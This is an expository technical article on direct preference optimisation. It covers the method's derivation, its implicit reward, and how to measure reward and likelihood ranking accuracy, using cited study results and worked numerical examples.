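# Evaluating direct preference optimisation by reward ranking accuracy and generation quality

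## What DPO trains and the two things it produces

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model so that its answers better match people's preferences. It is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a more direct alternative to reinforcement learning, which developers had until then used for this purpose. DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one that a labeller marked as better (the chosen answer) and one marked as worse (the rejected answer). The labeller may be a person or another language model. Preference pairs are appealing largely because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

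### From comparisons to a reward

Training on comparisons requires some account of how they come about. Most work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

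$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these win rates, and DPO depends on this.

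The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train an explicit reward model so that its scores make the labellers' choices probable under Bradley-Terry. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a linear layer on top that outputs a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model until the answers it samples score highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. RLHF takes a lot of computation and memory. The policy has to generate text throughout training, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct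 Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

### The derivation

DPO starts from the objective of that last phase, which is the expected reward minus a penalty. The best policy is the one that makes this quantity largest:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

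Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely write. The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only for answers resembling its training data, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

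To solve for the best policy, write out the KL term, flip the sign and divide by $\beta$. The task is now to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability reweighted by reward. If it were itself a probability distribution, the whole expression would be a KL divergence, and Gibbs' inequality puts the minimum of a KL divergence at the point where the two distributions are equal. But it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum over all answers repairs this:

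$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This sum is the partition function. It does not depend on $\pi$, so bringing it in shifts the objective by a constant and leaves the solution where it was. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ runs over every answer the model could possibly write. The formula becomes useful when read backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

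$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences. When one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability that mentions no reward at all, only the policy and the reference model. DPO then puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

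$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward, and the difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. At the first training step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, weighting each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. This weight is close to one when the implicit reward of the rejected answer is far above that of the chosen answer, and close to zero when it is far below. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

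They also proved that the substitution loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability, any reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

That equivalence with RLHF assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, dropped this assumption and derived what DPO converges to when chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, so the implicit reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This reward measures how much more typical an answer is of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones, which may or may not match its quality.

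### What β and the reference model do

A large $\beta$ keeps the optimal policy close to the reference model, and lowering it makes the policy follow the reward more closely, including any errors in the reward. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, that the reference model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and that B's true reward is higher by 1. The optimal policy then writes B about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5. Because DPO does not penalise the divergence on fresh samples as RLHF does, Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, calls the final KL distance static, meaning that the dataset and the choice of $\beta$ fix it in advance.

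The implicit reward measures how far training has moved an answer's probability from its value under the reference model, so an answer can gain a lot of probability and still be unlikely. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward is about 0.70 for B and −0.30 for A. The margin of 1 exactly matches the true difference, but the policy still generates A more often than B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build on cases like this to argue that DPO's guarantees depend on a reference model that is already reasonably well aligned.

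The reference model is normally the SFT model. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on only the chosen answers, so that the training pairs are not too different from what the model would generate.

### On-policy and off-policy data

The DPO loss doesn't depend on who wrote the two answers. Answers are on-policy if the model being trained generated them and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, such as another model, a person or a public dataset. In the original procedure, developers sample both answers from the reference model, so the data is on-policy at the first step and slightly more off-policy at each later one. Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to use existing preference datasets instead, and many did.

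Online DPO, which Mistral used for its Ministral 3 models, is at the on-policy end. During training, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one (*Ministral 3*, 2026). Mistral's team found this significantly better than offline DPO at matching human preferences, and especially useful against faults the model itself produces, such as answers that never end. This makes sense because a fixed dataset written by other models may not contain those faults.

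*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model family, describes off-policy pairs in which the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse, but training it on the same kind of answers paired with bad ones improved it on many benchmarks. The team attributes the improvement to the gap in quality within each pair. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, however, improving the chosen answers helped even when the gap was held constant, while changing the rejected answers made little difference.

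The Olmo 3 recipe also nearly satisfies Pan and colleagues' independence assumption, because two separate models write the two answers. Under their formula, an implicit reward trained to convergence on such pairs would measure how much more likely the large Qwen model is than the small one to produce a given text. That reward might well rank strong answers above weak ones, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it would correctly rank two good answers from a third model.

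Which source of data works better seems to depend on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on each kind, with the same preference model labelling both sets. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline's. The figures are win rates in per cent, corrected for answer length, after one round of DPO:

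| Model | Before DPO | Off-policy pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

For Zephyr, the order reversed in a second round. After a first round on off-policy pairs, on-policy pairs added 12.5 points, while more off-policy pairs added only 3.0. Sun and colleagues infer that a model early in alignment needs diverse answers, which its own samples do not supply, and that a more developed model needs high-quality ones. This is plausible but not settled, since the comparison covers only three models and one benchmark. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, is consistent with the Llama result. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with pairs built from its own answers, but gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, with pairs another model had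 written.

DPO remains in regular use, mostly as one of several training stages. The Olmo 3 team ran it between SFT and reinforcement learning, Mistral ended both its instruction and its reasoning recipes with online DPO, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one epoch of offline, length-normalised DPO after distillation from a teacher model. It does not always work without adjustment. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a first run on Olmo 3's public pairs made the model less accurate, until the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance load between its parts. Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", since most laboratories now have the resources for methods with higher peak performance.

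### One network, two uses

An RLHF pipeline produces two separate networks, a policy that generates text and a reward model that scores it. After DPO, a single set of trained weights does both jobs. To generate, one samples from $\pi_\theta$. To rank existing answers from any source, one computes each answer's probability under the policy and under the reference model, then compares the implicit rewards. Ranking requires no sampling, but it does require the reference model, so someone who has only the final weights can test generation but not the implicit reward. Implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, because the derivation discards a term that depends on the prompt.

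Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, combined both uses in one loop. They sampled several answers to each prompt from a DPO-trained model, used the model's implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs in another round of DPO. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.0 points for a Zephyr model and 9.4 for a Llama 3 model, with no new outside labels. So the ranking was informative, but it was biased towards longer answers. Without correction, the winners averaged 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues had to subtract a length penalty, and they mixed in some of the original preference data because they did not trust the implicit reward alone.

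Evaluating a DPO-trained model therefore involves two questions. The first is whether the model writes better answers than it did before training, or than a rival does. Evaluators usually measure this by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. The second is whether the model's implicit reward ranks the better of two answers higher. Reward accuracy measures this as the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. It differs from likelihood ranking accuracy, which compares only the probabilities the policy assigns to the two answers.

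In theory, ranking accuracy and generation quality should agree, because the policy that is optimal for the true reward has an implicit reward that orders every pair as the true reward does. But a real model is trained on a finite set of pairs and stops short of that optimum, so the two measures can disagree. The tests also use different text. Win rate is measured on answers the model generates (on-policy), while ranking tests usually use off-policy pairs, which may include answers the model would almost never write.

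## How to compute ranking accuracy from a DPO model

A ranking test needs four log-probabilities for each preference pair: those of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model. Evaluators then subtract these values and count the correctly ranked pairs, but they do both in different ways. One well-known model scores 42% or 53% on the same pairs depending on the method.

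### The procedure

Start from preference pairs that the model did not see in training. For each pair:

1. Format the prompt exactly as in training, including the chat template, the fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins.
2. Run the policy over the prompt and the chosen answer, and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). Do the same for the rejected answer.
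3. Repeat this with the reference model, on exactly the same tokens.
4. For each answer, subtract the reference model's total from the policy's total and multiply by $\beta$. The result is the implicit reward.
5. Score the pair 1 if the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, 0 if the rejected answer does, and ½ if the two are equal.

The average score over all pairs is the reward accuracy.

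A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, so the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum,

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. One pass over the text gives every term.

Several details can go wrong without causing an error message. The most obvious is the chat template. According to the *DPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used training library, the software applies the template automatically to conversational datasets, but a separate evaluation script has to apply it itself. The sum should also exclude prompt tokens. Including them doesn't affect a comparison of totals, because both answers follow the same prompt, but it distorts any per-token average. Finally, the totals need a more precise format than bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language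 models, because it represents numbers between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5.

The value of $\beta$ does not affect reward accuracy, because it multiplies both rewards by the same positive number and so cannot change which is higher. An evaluator can therefore compute reward accuracy for a model whose developers never published $\beta$.

The half-point for ties follows the definition in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle differing user preferences, counts only strict wins, so a tie is an error. Exact ties are rare once training is under way, but they can arise when the software cuts off long answers and two answers differ only after the cut. Before the first training step, however, all implicit rewards are zero, so every pair is a tie. The half-point rule then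 gives 50%, which is right for a model that has learned nothing from the pairs, while the strict rule gives 0%. Hugging Face's training log uses the strict rule, so its accuracy curve can start near zero and jump to about 50% as soon as the ties break, even though this jump does not reflect learning.

Holding both models in memory roughly doubles the memory required. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, which introduced the RewardBench benchmark, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out that evaluators can instead run the policy and the reference model one after the other. Evaluators need to store only two log-probability totals per pair from the reference run, and can reuse them for every later checkpoint with the same reference model. The Allen Institute for AI's software documentation, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, describes saving memory in the same way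 during training, by storing the reference log-probabilities for the whole dataset and then removing the reference model from memory. RewardBench has a public script for evaluating DPO models, separate from the one for explicit reward models.

### Three measures that share a name

Reward accuracy depends on how far training moved each answer's probability, and likelihood ranking accuracy on where the probabilities ended up. Likelihood ranking accuracy also has a length-normalised form, which compares averages per token. A pair counts as right when:

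- **reward accuracy:** $\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} > \log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$
- **likelihood ranking accuracy:** $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) > \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$
- **length-normalised likelihood ranking accuracy:** $\dfrac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) > \dfrac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$

Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected answer has 80. The policy gives them log-probabilities of −120 and −110, the reference model gives them −130 and −112, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

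| Measure | Chosen | Rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 0.1 × (−120 + 130) = 1.0 | 0.1 × (−110 + 112) = 0.2 | right |
| Likelihood | −120 | −110 | wrong |
| Likelihood per token | −1.20 | −1.375 | right |

Under the reference model, the rejected answer's total log-probability was 18 higher than the chosen answer's. Training narrowed the gap by 8, which makes the reward margin positive, but the rejected answer's total is still 10 higher. Much of that difference comes from length, because every token adds a negative number to the total. At about −1.2 per token, the chosen answer's 20 extra tokens lower its total by about 24.

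Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a labeller would pick the chosen answer, but a margin of 0.01 or 5 would count as equally correct.

The best measure depends on the purpose. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider likelihood ranking more important in practice than reward accuracy, because users sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. But they present likelihood ranking as a way to study how training works, not as a measure of a model's quality. They are also wary of the length-normalised form, since it is unclear how one would sample text according to a per-token average. The argument about sampling has little force when the DPO model is used as a reward model to rank answers from other sources.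 The relevant score is then the one used for ranking, which in DPO's derivation is the implicit reward.

Implicit rewards are also sums over tokens, so the gap between two answers can grow with their length. *Limite 1B* avoids this by training with the mean log-ratio per token instead of the sum, and raises $\beta$ to 5 to suit the smaller numbers. In the example, before multiplying by $\beta$, the chosen answer would get 10/100 = 0.10 and the rejected answer 2/80 = 0.025, so the chosen answer still ranks higher. But if the rejected answer had gained 9 instead of 2, the chosen answer would have the higher sum (10 against 9) and the rejected answer the higher mean (0.1125 against 0.100).

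An evaluator therefore has to know which loss the developers used. Hugging Face's library sums by default and offers normalisation as an option, whereas Ai2's code, which its Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 recipes use, normalises by default. Zhou and Li scored Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model with the summed log-ratio and found 55.4% of pairs ranked correctly. If the model's training followed Ai2's default, they scored a slightly different reward from the one used in training, and accuracy with the normalised reward could be higher or lower.

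### Why published figures are hard to compare

Papers use "ranking accuracy" for any of these measures, and the choice among them is only part of the difficulty. Tie rules vary, and so does the number of answers per prompt. Chen and colleagues computed both forms of likelihood ranking accuracy for many open models, on samples of 1,000 examples per dataset. These are their results, in per cent, for Tulu-2-DPO-7B, an older Ai2 model:

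| Test data | Chance | Likelihood | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (test set) | 50 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test set) | 50 | 23.4 | 45.3 |
| Alpaca Farm, without ties | 50 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| Alpaca Farm, with ties | n/a | 36.4 | 40.3 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 50 | 77.7 | 94.4 |
| UltraFeedback, all four answers in order | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Normalisation alone changes the score by 22 points on the Stanford set. Without it, the score is far below chance, but this has little to do with DPO. All 14 models that Chen and colleagues tested on the set scored between 23.1% and 24.8%, including GPT-2, a small, old model with no preference training. The likely cause is length, since chosen answers tend to be longer and longer answers have lower total likelihood.

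The dataset in the row with ties includes pairs on which human labellers split evenly. The model gets such a pair right only if the likelihoods it assigns to the two answers are within 0.01 of each other. These ties are in the labels, unlike the ties between rewards in step 5, and most datasets leave out such pairs.

The UltraFeedback figure is far below the others, but it comes from a harder test. Each prompt has four answers, and the model counts as correct only if it puts all four in the right order. There are 24 possible orders, so random guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time. Zhou and Li use a pairwise rule and also a stricter one, which requires the model to rank the best of four answers above the other three. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time under the stricter rule, and the Tulu 3 model's accuracy falls from 55.4% on pairs to 31.1%.

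Some scores labelled as rewards are likelihoods. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, sets the reference probability to 1 for every answer when the reference model is unavailable. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the reward reduces to $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the resulting accuracy is likelihood ranking accuracy. Zhou and Li's comparison also includes EndoRM, a score for ordinary language models that sums token log-probabilities, giving each token 0.93 times the weight of the one before. Roughly the first ten tokens therefore carry half of the total weight. With an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, EndoRM reached 61.3%, above the 55.4% of the Tulu 3 DPO reward. The base models differ, so the gap doesn't show that a likelihood makes a better reward, but readers could easily conclude that it does if both numbers appeared under one heading.

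### When the reference model is missing or wrong

Developers usually release the final model but sometimes don't release the reference model or say which one they used. Lambert and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring 14 DPO models on RewardBench with and without a reference model. Without one, the comparison is between $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so the test also shows how much reward accuracy and likelihood ranking accuracy differ on the same pairs.

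Average scores fell for all 14 models, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points. The table gives four of them, with the change in each section of the benchmark. (The averages don't match the main RewardBench leaderboard, where Tulu-2-DPO-13B has 73.4, so the differences are more informative than the levels.)

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
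| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Accuracy fell most on safety, where every model lost at least 9.8 points and Nous-Hermes lost nearly 50. On reasoning, 11 of the 14 models improved, possibly because many of the reasoning pairs compare correct code with the same code containing a bug, so the two answers differ by only a token or two. Length then hardly matters, and a good language model already assigns a lower probability to the buggy token than to the correct one. The reference model does too, so dividing by its probability removes that information from the score.

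The three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points on ordinary chat when the reference model was removed, while the other 11 models all scored lower. Lambert and colleagues name Qwen among the developers who say only that a model was "trained with DPO", without identifying the reference model. Perhaps the reference model in the test wasn't the one Qwen used. But the same three models scored well on reasoning with that reference, so a mismatch alone may not explain the gains.

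A wrong reference model can be worse than none. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but different base model, accuracy dropped to about the level of random guessing. The algebra makes this unsurprising. If the evaluator uses some other model $\pi'$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the score becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}=\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi'(y\mid x)}.$$

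The extra term measures differences between the two models that have nothing to do with the preference data, and it can easily outweigh the implicit reward. In the worked example, suppose the substitute gives log-probabilities of −125 and −118 where the true reference model gives −130 and −112. The rewards become 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.8 for the rejected one, so the pair is now ranked incorrectly, even though the log-probabilities from the two reference models differ by less than 0.08 per token.

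The best first guess for the reference model is the checkpoint from which DPO started, because training software normally uses it. Hugging Face's library does so whenever the user specifies no reference. That checkpoint is usually the SFT model, and using the pretrained base model instead would make the score include everything that supervised fine-tuning changed. The reference can be harder to identify when developers use other recipes. Some run several rounds of DPO and reset the reference model at each one, and Hugging Face's library can synchronise it with the policy during training. Others, including the Olmo 3 team, continue with reinforcement learning after DPO, so the released weights also contain changes from that later stage.

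If the training pairs are public, the evaluator can use them to check a guessed reference model. With the right model, the average DPO loss on those pairs should be clearly below 0.69, its value before training, and reward accuracy should be well above 50%. A candidate that fails is probably the wrong model, although passing doesn't prove that it is the right one. If no candidate passes, the evaluator can still report likelihood ranking accuracy, as long as it is labelled as such.

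### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model ranks a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 70% on 183 pairs, the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval is 70% plus or minus 6.6 points. Another model with 65% on a different set of that size might well be just as good. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and getting it down to one point either way, at 70%, takes about 8,100.

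A benchmark's category scores often rest on far fewer pairs than its overall score. The formula is also unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. The smallest subset in RewardBench has 28 pairs, and for a model that ranks all of them correctly the formula gives an error of zero. But a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 28 right about one time in 20. A Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, handles such cases better.

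Pairs that share a prompt or an answer aren't independent. Zhou and Li's benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers. Each set has 12 prompts, and each prompt favours one answer over the other three, which makes 39,492 possible comparisons. For a score of 55%, treating every comparison as independent would give a margin of error of about half a point, while counting each set only once would give about 3 points. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons gives an estimate of the correct margin, which lies between the two.

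When two models take the same test, it's better to compare them pair by pair. Suppose that model A is right and model B wrong on $b$ pairs, and that B is right and A wrong on $c$. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 pairs, $b=60$ and $c=40$, model A leads by 2 points and the interval is about 2 points either way, so the lead is borderline. If both models score around 70%, ignoring the pairing makes the interval twice as wide. None of these formulas covers variation between training runs. Measuring that requires retraining the model with different random seeds, as Razin and colleagues did.

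### Label noise and the ceiling on accuracy

A larger test set doesn't correct for unreliable labels. Some labels are mistakes, and others record a choice on which reasonable people differ, so even a model that always ranked the better answer higher would sometimes contradict the label. Lambert and colleagues cite an accuracy ceiling of 60% to 70% for older preference sets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summarisation data, because labellers often disagreed.

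Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the model's own. A model with true accuracy $a$ will then have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\,\varepsilon=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.3$, a perfect model scores 70%, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 62%, and a model that guesses scores 50%. Label noise therefore lowers the maximum score and narrows the gaps between models. Here a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 4, and detecting it takes about six times as many pairs as it would with clean labels.

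When a dataset has several labels per pair, the rate at which labellers agree limits how high ranking accuracy can go. If each labeller independently picks the more popular answer with probability $q$, two labellers agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to $q=0.8$, so no model could match a single labeller's choices more than 80% of the time. If some pairs are harder than others, the maximum accuracy is lower for the same agreement rate. Using majority votes as labels raises this maximum. If each labeller picks the more popular answer 70% of the time, a majority of three does so 78% of the time. But Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have a single rater or publish only the combined result, so evaluators cannot estimate the noise. The Alpaca Farm validation set is an exception because it includes individual votes from four raters per pair.

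The assumption that label errors are unrelated to the model's errors often fails. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the preferences. In the Stanford set, the chosen answer is a Reddit comment that got more upvotes than another despite being posted later. A model that has learned a source's biases from similar training data can score higher than the formula allows without being any better at recognising good answers. RewardBench tries to avoid this problem by using pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or factual error in the other, so that a good reward model could in principle reach 100%.

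Label noise can't explain every low score. In Lambert and colleagues' comparison, leading explicit reward models averaged about 75% across four older preference sets, while most DPO models scored close to 50% on the same labels. Some of the explicit models had trained on data from the same sources as those sets, but the Starling reward models had not, and the larger of them still scored 71%.

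## Why DPO can lower its loss without correcting a wrong ranking

DPO rarely changes which of two existing answers a model gives the higher probability. The table shows the likelihood ranking accuracy (in per cent, without length normalisation) that Chen and colleagues measured for two 7-billion-parameter models before and after DPO.

| Test data | Zephyr, before | Zephyr, after | Tulu 2, before | Tulu 2, after |
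|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 46.2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 23.5 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Alpaca Farm, without ties | 41.5 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9 | 79.6 | 77.8 | 77.7 |

DPO moved no score by more than 0.7 points, or 1.4 with length normalisation, so the scores after DPO are mostly those of the models it started from. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reference model's role in the DPO loss, which can fall a long way on a pair of responses while the model still ranks them wrongly.

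### The loss at which a ranking flips

The loss on a single pair can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the policy's log-ratio in favour of the chosen answer, meaning its log-probability for that answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. Training changes $m$ but not $c$, the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected answer. Before training, $m=-c$, so the two cancel and the loss is $\log 2$.

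The policy ranks the pair correctly by likelihood when $m\ge 0$, which is the same as $\beta(m+c)\ge\beta c$. Since the loss falls as $\beta(m+c)$ rises, the ranking is correct if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

In the worked example, the chosen and rejected answers have log-probabilities of −120 and −110 under the policy, and −130 and −112 under the reference model. The reference model's log-probability is therefore higher for the rejected answer, by $c=18$. With $\beta=0.1$, training has cut the loss from 0.693 to 0.371 and made the reward margin positive. But the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, and will do so until the loss falls below 0.153.

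The required loss drops quickly as the reference model's error grows:

| $c$ | Loss needed for a correct ranking ($\beta=0.1$) |
|---|---|
| −18 | 1.95 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 18 | 0.153 |
| 50 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 |

The reference model already ranks the pair in the first row correctly, and the pair stays correctly ranked even if its loss rises to nearly three times its starting value. A model's average loss is therefore a poor indicator of how many pairs it ranks correctly.

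Large values of $c$ are common, because whole answers often differ by tens of units in total log-probability. Chen and colleagues list extreme cases from HH-RLHF, with $c$ computed using Pythia 2.8B, a small open research model. In one, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of further advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Here $c$ is 458, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the model ranked the chosen answer higher.

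The gradient also weakens before the ranking flips. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, whatever its $c$. In the worked example, the weight has fallen to 0.31 at the current margin and will be 0.14 when the two likelihoods are equal. The gradient shrinks once the policy does better than the reference model on a pair, even if the policy still ranks the wrong answer higher. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), a reference model that misranks a pair pushes the sigmoid towards saturation. That is true once the policy has moved, but not at the first step, when all the weights are equal.

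A different loss function doesn't necessarily help. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, which is zero when $m+c$ equals a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where the developer chooses $\tau$. Chen and colleagues show that any pair with $c$ above that target stays wrongly ranked even at zero loss.

### What a perfectly trained model would do

Even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. Suppose that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the data record $\alpha$, the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. The loss is then smallest when the reward margin equals $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, because that margin predicts a preference rate of exactly $\alpha$. Dividing by $\beta$ and adding the reference model's own log-ratio gives the ideal policy $\pi^*$:

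$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=-c+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

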